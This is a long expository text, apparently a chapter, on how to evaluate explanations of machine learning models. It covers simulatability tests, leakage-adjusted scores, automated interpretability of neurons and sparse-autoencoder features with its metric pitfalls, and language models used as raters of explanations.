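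With Grad-CAM heat maps, participants identified the classifier's choice 69.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. They also had to identify the correct species, and when the classifier was wrong they did so only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. So people could often tell from the heat maps what the classifier had predicted, but this did not help them correct its mistakes.

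Participants did worse with BagNet, a classifier that adds up the evidence in each species' heat map and chooses the species with the highest total. The species it chooses therefore has the most strongly coloured map, yet participants identified that species only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suspect that the maps for the leading species looked too similar. A program could have identified BagNet's choice every time by adding up the numbers, so its score would have greatly overstated how much people could learn from these maps.

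### When an explanation gives away the answer

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the output without having to describe the reasoning behind it. For example, "We refused your application because your income is low" allows anyone to predict a refusal, but so does an irrelevant reason, as in "We refused your application because it is Tuesday." Leakage is almost unavoidable in ordinary language. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

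Their correction uses a program as the predictor. They trained T5, a language model from Google, to predict the explained model's answer, and randomly hid either the input or the explanation during training. This allowed them to test T5 later with the input alone, the explanation alone, or both. If T5 can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. For each example,

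gain = (1 if right with input and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with input alone, otherwise 0).

The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, averages the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the midpoint:

LAS = ½ × (average gain when leaking + average gain when not leaking).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the predictor is right 56 times without the explanation and 80 times with it, a gain of 30 points. For the other 20, it is right 14 times without the explanation and 10 times with it, a loss of 20 points. The ordinary gain over all 100 is 20 points, but LAS is only 5, because the explanations that do not leak mislead the predictor.

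The correction greatly changed the results on a set of commonsense questions. T5 correctly predicted 92.3% of one model's answers with that model's explanations, compared with 90.1% for answers that people had explained. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, and the people's had 14.7.

LAS does not remove leakage completely. In the leaking group, the predictor can still get the answer from the explanation, so the gain there mostly depends on how hard the answer was to predict from the input. An evaluator should report the two averages separately and pay more attention to the non-leaking one. But the non-leaking group can be very small. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 30.

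To test whether T5 was a good substitute for a person, three of the researchers took its place on 600 examples. By their counts, T5 and the person had the same gain (−1, 0 or 1) on 351 examples, compared with about 296 expected by chance. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the person. Often the person had already predicted the answer from the input and did not need the explanation.

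Online workers also rated explanations slightly higher when the explanations leaked the answer, meaning that T5 could predict it from the explanation alone. Leakage predicted their ratings better than whether the explanation helped T5.

### Training a second model with explanations

Another way to prevent leakage is to withhold explanations during the test. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2020) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the explained model, the teacher. Some students are also trained on the teacher's explanations, but none receive them at test time, so the explanations can't give away the answers.

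For example, the bank could train two students on the same 500 loan decisions and give only the second the explanations. If the first student predicts 78% of new decisions correctly and the second 84%, the explanations raised accuracy by six percentage points. The bank should repeat this with different numbers of training examples, since a student with 50,000 decisions might learn the pattern without explanations.

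Explanations written by people helped the students in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. Among automatic methods, attention weights helped most. These are the numbers some networks use to control how much each word contributes at a given step. The ranking of methods was moderately to highly consistent across students and settings. But a student can use hundreds of exact weights that a person would never read, and attention weights may suit a student that has its own attention mechanism. The result shows which explanations help train a program, and people may prefer or need quite different ones.

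To evaluate concept-based explanations of text classifiers, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained student with a language model that received all its information in its instructions. Each "concept" was a pattern in the classifier's internal activity, shown as the words that activated it most and its importance for each class. The language model received a description of the task and the concepts, and in some versions also examples of the classifier's predictions. It then had to predict the classifier's output for new texts that came without explanations.

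OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini completed 24,560 versions of the experiment for about $7, whereas a human study on this scale would have been very expensive. The best method of finding concepts was non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents the model's internal activity as a combination of patterns that can be added but not subtracted. Two other common methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked lower than having no explanation.

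The explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, apparently because it could classify the texts itself. They clearly helped when the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with "Class_0". Hiding the names makes it harder for the predictor to ignore the explanations, but it also means that explanations can help just by revealing what the classes are. If a concept with the words "operation" and "hospital" is important for Class_0, the predictor may learn only that Class_0 means surgeons, and nothing about how this particular classifier recognises them.

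Two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models produced similar rankings in a smaller experiment. This suggests that the rankings don't depend heavily on the choice of language model, but all three models could share blind spots that people don't have. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

### People and programs with the same material

Programs have sometimes reproduced a human ranking of explanation methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that trained programs did best with LIME, next best with Anchors and worst without explanations, the same order Hase and Bansal found with human participants. Such programs might therefore help to screen methods before a user study.

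In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) showed photographs of angry and happy faces to 62 people and to an emotion classifier, hiding all but the pixels that an explanation method ranked as most important. People recognised the emotions best with the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation and worst with those chosen by plain gradients, but the classifier's accuracy did not clearly rank the methods.

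Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic scores don't represent what helps people, but their classifier was a poor choice for testing this. It was right about 59% of the time on complete photographs, while calling every face happy would have been right 61% of the time. Since it can't tell happy faces from angry ones, it is unlikely to rank partial views of them well. The participants were also naming the emotion rather than predicting the classifier's answer. Guided backpropagation seemed to make them repeat the classifier's errors more often. The researchers count this against the method, but in a prediction test those answers would have been correct.

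*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the altered-input test to self-explanations, with both people and GPT-4 as predictors. It scores explanations on precision, which is how often predictions based on an explanation match the explained model's answers, and generality, which is the variety of questions for which the explanation allows a prediction. The design can show whether GPT-4 draws the same conclusions as people from an explanation, but because the predictors always had the explanation, it can't measure how much the explanation helped either of them.

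Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing step, in which the predictor sees no explanation. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether a bowling alley could replace its pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. In the first phase, the predictor saw the model's answer to the original question and had to predict its answer to an altered one. In the second phase, the predictor also saw the model's self-explanation, which was either reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it.

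Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's outputs with and without its explanations. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. There were 100 questions of each of seven kinds, so the gain was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could plausibly be due to chance.

Two language models also served as judges in the same test. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 0.30 for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and 0.15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1. These figures are not directly comparable with the human result, although they seem to show that explanations help language models far more than people. They cover explanations from three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3) and many more questions than people saw. More importantly, the model judges could say they were unable to guess,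 which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no.

Hong and Roth's detailed results allow a closer comparison. The table shows the change when explanations became available. The judges' figures are averages over the seven kinds of question for GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, while the human figures cover both types of GPT-4 explanation.

| Predictor | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
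|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% → 100% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% → 85% | 84% → 86% | 44% → 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 81% | 84% → 86% | 54% → 70% |

Both judges improved mainly by answering more questions. On the questions they answered, they were only about two points more accurate with explanations, much like the people. The rest of the gain still has value, because the judges stayed accurate while answering questions they had previously declined. But if declined questions were scored as coin tosses, the gains would fall from 30 and 16 points to about 13 and 7. The judges' forced guesses might well have been better than a coin toss, especially without explanations, so the fair difference between judges and people could be even smaller.

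The judges were also poor at imitating people's predictions. Hong and Roth report that GPT-3.5 gave the same yes or no as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1, a more capable judge, matched these participants no better, averaging about 57% in both phases. Random guessing would match them 50% of the time.

### Choosing the altered questions

Hong and Roth produced the altered questions in seven ways. For three of them, a language model wrote a follow-up question whose answer it thought it could guess from the first answer. The other four made more specific changes:

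- They replaced a key term with a related one.
- They changed a word such as "all" to a stronger or weaker one, such as "some".
- They added facts that were relevant to the answer.
- They changed an assumption, for example by supposing that someone had modified the Oscars to meet the specifications for bowling pins.

The kind of question affected people's scores much more than the explanations did. Without explanations, people predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers correctly when the question changed a word like "all", but only 36% when it changed an assumption. Explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +6 points, depending on the kind of question. The kind of question on which explanations helped most also differed between the two judges.

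Hong and Roth consider a set of questions more informative if it produces larger gains. This rule is risky for an evaluator because it selects the questions on which explanations look best. Choosing the alterations before seeing any results, based on what users are likely to encounter or what the explanation claims, would be safer. If the bank says that income caused a refusal, the test should include applicants for whom only income changes and applicants for whom everything except income changes.

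### Judges that do not need the explanation

Without GPT-4's reasoning, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the altered question contained extra facts. With the reasoning, it predicted 83%. The small gain may reflect GPT-4.1's accuracy more than the quality of the explanations, since it had few errors to correct. On the same questions, the reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60% to 82%.

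A capable judge can also go wrong by working out its own answer and assuming that the explained model will agree. This might have happened when GPT-4.1 predicted Llama 3.3's answers to questions with extra facts. GPT-4.1 made a prediction about 95% of the time, but was right on only 30% of the questions without Llama's justifications and 33% with them.

Evaluators can partly control for this by including many questions that the explained model gets wrong, as Hase and Bansal did. Evaluators should also report the judge's accuracy without explanations, since a two-point gain from 60% means something very different from a two-point gain from 97%. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models probably need even less help with such questions.

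### Repeating the first answer

Some predictors anchor on the model's original answer, expecting it to stay the same without considering how the question has changed. The explained models changed their answers to about 35% of the questions with extra facts, so always predicting the original answer would have been right about 65% of the time. On questions with a changed assumption, it would have been right about 47% of the time.

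Hong and Roth found that explanations generally made the judges repeat the original answer less often. The share of repeated answers fell most, by 20 to 30 points, when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the altered question. Hong and Roth describe this as a useful correction, but a judge that stops repeating a wrong answer does not necessarily predict the model better, because if GPT-4 makes the same mistake again, the correct prediction is that mistake.

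It would be more useful to report accuracy separately for questions where the model changed its answer and questions where it didn't. A predictor that always repeats the original answer scores 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, regardless of how many questions are in each.

### Persuasive detail

Participants' written comments suggest why their confidence rose much more than their accuracy. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The comparison was relevant and sounded reasonable, but it did not determine the model's next answer.

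In other cases, the explanation did not mention the condition that the new question changed. Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. An evaluator can look for this difference by asking participants which part of the explanation they used and checking whether changing the corresponding part of the input affects the model. Confidence ratings are still worth collecting, because a large rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy is a warning that users may rely too much on an explanation.

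### Usefulness and faithfulness

A gain shows that an explanation helped a particular judge predict a particular model on the chosen inputs. This is useful to someone who has to anticipate the model's output, such as a loan officer advising a customer before she applies. A gain does not show that the officer will make better decisions with the model's help. Participants in the bird experiment often knew which species the classifier had chosen without knowing whether the choice was right.

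Whether a gain is also evidence of faithfulness is more contentious. Hong and Roth, following Chen and colleagues, describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. But they also say explanations can improve predictions while being after-the-fact or merely persuasive, and they do not claim that the self-explanations in their study were faithful. This more cautious position is easier to defend, since even the unfaithful "low income" letter produced a gain among ordinary applicants.

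Self-explanations can also improve predictions by teaching the predictor about the subject. In Hong and Roth's study, one explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant used this to predict the model's answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch at school. The fact would have helped just as much if the participant had read it in an encyclopedia, and a model that knew it might still have reached its answer in some other way. An evaluator could test for this by substituting another model's explanation of the same answer. If predictions improve just as much, the improvement isn't evidence that the original explanation describes the model that wrote it.

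An explanation may be faithful even if it doesn't improve the judge's predictions. The judge may already have predicted well without it, or may have been unable to use the information. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples by the time they made predictions.

Prediction tests can provide stronger evidence against an explanation when the altered inputs separate the stated reason from other possible reasons. Moving the applicants showed that the "low income" letter was wrong, whereas predictions based on a letter that gave the postcode as the reason would be correct for all 100 decisions before and after the move. If the bank didn't already know how its model worked, it would still have to rule out anything else that changes with the postcode, such as the local rate of unpaid loans.

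## Judging descriptions of a network's internal parts

Researchers also use prediction to test descriptions of a network's internal parts. If a part responds to dog breeds, someone who knows this should be able to predict which texts will activate it.

A neuron is one of a network's basic computing units. Its activation is the number it produces for a given input, and it "fires" when that number is high. Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that ideally correspond to one thing each. They often do this by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the original network's activity from a few active features at a time.

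A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe or check by hand. In most projects, one language model writes the descriptions and another scores them.

### Descriptions written and scored by GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe the procedure:

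1. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the 20 texts that activated it most, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a short description.
2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the description and some texts without the activations. It predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

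The scores were mostly low. In layer 10, for example, the average was 0.147. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and most of these were not very interesting. A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator used a good description badly, or that no short description fits the neuron.

GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than human contractors did, and it was also worse than people at simulating neurons. Both gaps may have closed since, because GPT-4 is now several generations old.

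Another worry was that one copy of GPT-4 might write descriptions that another copy could use but people could not. Bills and colleagues therefore asked people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. This suggests that the high-scoring descriptions are readable, but a description that is too broad could still score well and appeal to people. One of the researchers noticed during the project that GPT-4's descriptions were overly broad.

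They also repeatedly adjusted combinations of neurons to raise their scores, and the average reached 0.718. The resulting combinations may be easier to describe, but optimising for a score makes it weaker evidence, so they need a separate test.

### Cheaper tests

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge must produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Paulo and colleagues, uses two simpler tests.

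In detection, the judge reads a description of a feature and a few texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source AI tools, describes one such test in a blog post. The researchers drew activating texts from the whole range of activation strengths and added 20 random texts that did not activate the feature. The judge saw five texts at a time.

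In fuzzing, the researchers mark some words in each text, and the judge decides whether the marked words fit the description. For a feature that responded to the tight end, a position in American football, marks around "tight end" before a player's name were correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches were wrong. A vague description such as "text about football" might pass detection but fail fuzzing, because it doesn't specify which words the feature responds to.

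Other details of the procedure also affect the score. The main finding of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) is that "pipeline choices dominate autointerpretability score variance". Scores from two projects are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same judge, instructions and way of choosing texts.

### A feature that fires on dogs

Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 1,000 texts, and those 20 are all about dogs. Another 80 texts are about other animals, so 100 are about animals.

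Recall is the share of the firing texts that fit the description, and precision is the share of the fitting texts on which the feature fires. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The description "animals" has a recall of 20/20 = 1.0, a precision of 20/100 = 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. The table compares it with the correct description, with one that is too narrow (five of the dog texts mention poodles) and with a judge that always predicts silence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on firing texts and the accuracy on silent ones.

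| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Animals | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 92% | 96% |
| Poodles | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 98.5% | 62.5% |
| Always silent | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined | 98% | 50% |

A test that shows only texts where a feature fires measures recall, so it can't distinguish "animals" from "dogs" as a description of a feature that fires only on dogs. Accuracy is no better, because if the feature fires on 2% of texts, always predicting that it won't fire scores 98%, which is higher than the score for "animals".

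Adding random silent texts helps little. If a detection test uses the 20 firing texts and 20 random silent ones, only one or two of the silent texts will be about other animals. A judge who relies on the description "animals" will still be correct on about 96% of the texts.

Correlation has the same problem when the evaluator chooses the texts this way. Bills and colleagues reported some scores from "top-and-random" samples, which mix the most strongly activating texts with random ones. In the dog example, sampling the 20 firing texts and 20 random ones raises the correlation for "animals" from 0.43 to about 0.92.

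An evaluator who suspects a description is too broad should look for near misses, such as texts about cats and horses. If she adds many of them, she must also correct for how rare they are in ordinary text, or the description will look worse than it is.

### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for this kind of fault. For each neuron they started from the best available description and a list of the inputs that fit it. They then damaged the list in one of two ways:

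- In the missing labels test, they removed about half of the fitting inputs at random, as if the description were too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they added about as many random inputs as were already on the list, as if it were too broad.

A usable metric should give the damaged list a lower score. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real models (image and language) and in simulations of ideal neurons. The table shows how often some common metrics' scores fell in the real models.

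| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |

AUC is the probability that the judge rates a random firing input higher than a random silent one. Many detection and fuzzing studies report it. The other metrics that passed were intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the description and fire, divided by the number that do either), cosine similarity, and AUPRC, which summarises precision across levels of recall.

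Most failures occurred because the neuron fired rarely. In the simulations, every metric except recall detected the extra labels when the neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs. As firing became rarer, the failing metrics gave the correct and the overly broad descriptions almost the same score. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce features that fire rarely, so these metrics are least reliable for the features that researchers now describe most often.

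The researchers got nearly identical results when they used real broader categories instead of the random lists, which might seem artificial because nobody describes a neuron as "dogs and some random objects".

They also tested the metrics on cases where the correct description was known, mostly neurons in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, F1 0.81, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66. The metrics would probably do worse on neurons deeper inside the network, whose roles are usually less clear.

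Passing these tests doesn't make a metric reliable in every other respect. Cosine similarity, for example, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

Researchers still draw strong conclusions from the weaker tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful. The scores show that the descriptions help a judge find activating texts. But the description "animals" could score far higher on a detection test, even though the feature is inactive on 80% of the texts that fit it.

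### What people see in the strongest examples

In the most common human check, people see the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this measures only recall. Raters will reject "dogs" if the pictures show cars, but they will accept "animals" for a dog neuron because every picture shows an animal.

Letting raters choose between descriptions would help in that case, since they would probably prefer "dogs". But if the pictures that activate the neuron most happened to show only poodles, raters might prefer "poodles", because they would never see the terriers that activate it less. Even a careful rater can't correct for this without seeing more inputs.

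Having three online workers label all 50,000 pictures in one common collection of test images would cost about $600 per description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues developed a cheaper method in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), then revised the method and the results in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026).

The method saves money by using SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption fits an image, to select the pictures likely to affect the correlation most. Pictures with a higher chance of being selected count for less in the calculation, so that on average the selection doesn't bias the result.

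It also allows for raters' mistakes. The 2025 version estimated that workers were wrong 13% of the time, but the 2026 version raised the estimate to about 23% after a larger trial. Errors this frequent are a serious problem for rare concepts. If 20 of 1,000 pictures show a dog and a worker makes random errors 23% of the time, she will correctly mark about 15 of the dog pictures and wrongly mark about 225 of the others.

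A majority vote only partly solves this, so the researchers calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the votes and how common the concept is. Suppose they expect the concept in 5% of the selected pictures. If all three raters say yes, the probability that it is present is about 66%. If two of the three say yes, the probability is only about 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

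The 2026 study used 180 pictures per description and three raters per picture, which cost $2.16 per description, or $2,160 for 1,000 descriptions. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with a standard approach would have cost about $90,000.

Agreement among workers was low. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a Fleiss's kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for larger groups of raters) of 0.19 for one image classifier and 0.27 for the other. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated pictures for ten neurons with fairly clear concepts, compared with 0.40 for workers in that trial. Careful raters can therefore agree much more, although some disagreement came from the descriptions themselves. One method sometimes gave the description "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can reliably look for in a picture.

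### People and a program on the same neurons

The study used an automatic test with SigLIP to select five methods of describing neurons from a longer list, then compared them. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations rather than just the strongest ones.

MAIA, in which a language model runs its own experiments on a neuron, did worse than simpler methods, though it had looked better in earlier tests. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges clearly preferred its descriptions of artificial neurons to those of an older method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. The main automatic test of MAIA used each description to generate prompts for new images and measured whether the images activated the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests with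 generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to dogs, images generated from the description "poodles" would all activate it, and the test would not show that terriers activate it too.

Linear Explanations came first in both the human evaluation and the automatic test, which suggests that SigLIP can replace much of the human work. But the two results are not fully independent. Linear Explanations had learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, SigLIP scored them in the automatic test, and the main human results combined workers' votes with SigLIP's estimates. When the researchers counted the votes without SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations still came first for both classifiers, but its lead was statistically significant only over the other three methods, not over CLIP-Dissect as before.

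The trial with known image labels gives a better idea of what SigLIP can replace. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description. With fewer than 100 ratings, SigLIP alone worked best. Between 100 and 1,000, combining SigLIP with human ratings worked best. Above 1,000, which costs about $4 per description, human ratings alone worked best.

These thresholds probably make SigLIP look better than it is, because the researchers chose neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". In a separate simulation with 2,048 neurons, SigLIP performed close to chance when detecting the concepts of 217 of them, a weakness that an average score would hide. Online workers may also fail to recognise concepts that require specialist knowledge, and may therefore favour simpler descriptions.

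### Good scores from random networks

A description can score well even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including the models before training and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

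In a control, the trained models received random numbers in place of each word's usual representation, with new numbers each time the word appeared. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more clearly in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found that trained networks scored higher.

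This resembles the weight randomisation check for heat maps, except that the explanations changed. Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each network, so the features and descriptions were new, but the scores stayed similar.

The descriptions of random networks may well be true. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of activity, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires whenever the word "dog" appears. "The word dog" accurately describes this feature, but the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues suspect something like this but leave the exact mechanism open.

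They did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of words, as one would expect from more abstract concepts, while features in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words.

So a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The result doesn't show that features of trained models are meaningless, and an average over 100 features can't show whether any particular one is. Anyone claiming that a feature was learned should run the same procedure on a copy of the network with randomized weights, and check that the feature responds to more than one particular word.

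### What a part does when it fires

All of these scores concern when a neuron or feature fires, not how it affects the model's output. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help to count sentences. The description "full stops" would predict its activations perfectly in both cases.

Bills and colleagues also used a second score, but it doesn't solve this problem. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2's output changed, compared with the change from using the neuron's average activation. This shows whether errors in the predictions affect the output. But perfect predictions leave the output unchanged, whatever the neuron does, so the explanation "full stops" would still get a perfect score.

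*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, separates two tests. The first checks whether a neuron fires on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. Oikarinen and colleagues note that descriptions that Bills and colleagues had scored very highly received relatively low F1 scores here. The second test intervenes on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept that the model uses.

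An evaluator could suppress the neuron that fires on full stops and check whether capital letters become less likely after a full stop. Lindsey and colleagues obtained this kind of evidence when they swapped the "Texas" component for a California one.

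## Using a language model as rater or stand-in participant

When a language model predicts whether a feature will fire, evaluators can check the prediction against the network's real activations. When it judges whether the bank's letter is clear, or decides a loan application in the role of a loan officer, they have to put the same questions to people and compare the answers. Most of the evidence on these uses therefore consists of correlations with human studies, and such correlations are easy to overestimate.

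### Three ways to replace a person

An LLM rater scores an explanation against written criteria. The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Write one prompt that contains the background, the explanation, a definition of each criterion and the rating scale, and use it for every explanation.
2. If the ratings should represent a particular audience, start the prompt with a persona, such as a manager who has to make decisions from the results.
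3. Ask for the scores in a fixed format.
4. Send each prompt several times, because the same prompt can produce different scores. This can happen even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random.
5. Have people rate a sample of the same explanations.

A stand-in participant performs the study's task. For the bank, it would read an application and the loan model's recommendation, with or without the letter, and approve or refuse the loan. The evaluator collects many responses under each condition, usually at a higher temperature so that they vary, and calculates the same measures she would for loan officers, such as the share of wrong recommendations followed.

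The third approach is to train a model to predict human preferences. The developers of PASTA, a 2024 system for explanations of image classifiers, collected people's ratings of explanations and trained a model to predict ratings of new ones. An evaluator can check such a model by holding back some of the rated explanations, preferably all those from one explanation method, and comparing the predictions with the real ratings. The model will learn whatever influenced the raters, including their prejudices. Mohseni and colleagues' participants rated blocky heat maps lower than smooth ones without good reason, and a model trained on their ratings would probably do the same.

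### GPT-5.4 as a rater

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM rater. They trained four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, and explained them with five methods, including SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method called DiCE. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight criteria, with a one-sentence justification for each rating. It did this as four personas: a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. This produced 17,252 evaluation records.

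On average, GPT-5.4 rated the explanations high for clarity (5.70) and simplicity (5.03) but low for transparency (3.03) and actionability (2.89), or how much they help someone take the right next step. About 95% of the records averaged came from synthetic data, where nobody has a real decision to make.

To compare these ratings with people's, the researchers recruited 48 participants online. Each rated six explanations, all about whether the same telephone customer would cancel. The main comparison used the four without plots, a DiCE and a SHAP explanation for each of two models. The researchers averaged the ratings of each explanation on each criterion, which gave 32 human averages and 32 from GPT-5.4. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.693, which the researchers describe as strong.

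### One correlation for eight criteria

A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of scores and ignores the scores themselves. For n items without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It equals 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Pooling several criteria can produce a high correlation even when the model is no use for choosing between explanations. Suppose people and a model rate four explanations as follows:

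| Explanation | Clarity, people | Clarity, model | Actionability, people | Actionability, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| C | 5.3 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| D | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

On each criterion, the model ranks the explanations in the opposite order to people, so ρ is −1. But pooling all eight pairs gives a ρ of +0.52, because both people and the model rate the explanations higher for clarity than for actionability. With eight criteria whose scores were separated in the same way, ρ would be 0.97, although the model would still rank the worst explanation first on every criterion.

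The real criteria probably overlapped more than these do, so the 0.693 may include some agreement about the explanations. The correlations for single criteria are a better measure of that agreement. They ranged from 1.000 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability, but each has only four points. Four explanations have 24 possible orders, so a model that ordered them at random would match people perfectly about 4% of the time. The usual significance test also counts perfect reversals, which raises the probability to about 8%, so even a perfect correlation on four points misses the 5% threshold. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory.

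The actionability result may still be a useful warning. A value of −0.894 can occur only when one of the two sets of ratings consists of two tied pairs. Here the pairs are probably the two DiCE explanations and the two SHAP explanations. In the full set of records, GPT-5.4 rated DiCE the most actionable method. If it did so here too, people found the SHAP explanations more actionable, and an evaluator who relied on GPT-5.4 would have chosen the wrong method.

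Unlike a rank correlation, the average error shows how far apart the scores are. GPT-5.4's average ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.866 points on the seven-point scale. They were only 0.255 points higher overall, so subtracting that difference would leave most of the error. The average error was also more than twice the 0.40-point difference between GPT-5.4's average actionability ratings for DiCE and SHAP.

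### Rating faithfulness without running the model

One of the eight questions asked about faithfulness, or how closely the explanation reflected the explained model's real reasoning. GPT-5.4 couldn't check this because it couldn't run the explained model. But the prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, and the method alone accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. SHAP scored 2.2 points higher than LIME on average. GPT-5.4's training data presumably included a lot of text about both methods, so its ratings may partly reflect their reputations. The researchers could test this by removing or swapping the names.

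The ratings for transparency have the same problem. Explanations of logistic regression did best, which the researchers say is expected because linear models are easier to interpret. A rater who had learned this from textbooks could have produced the same pattern without reading the explanations.

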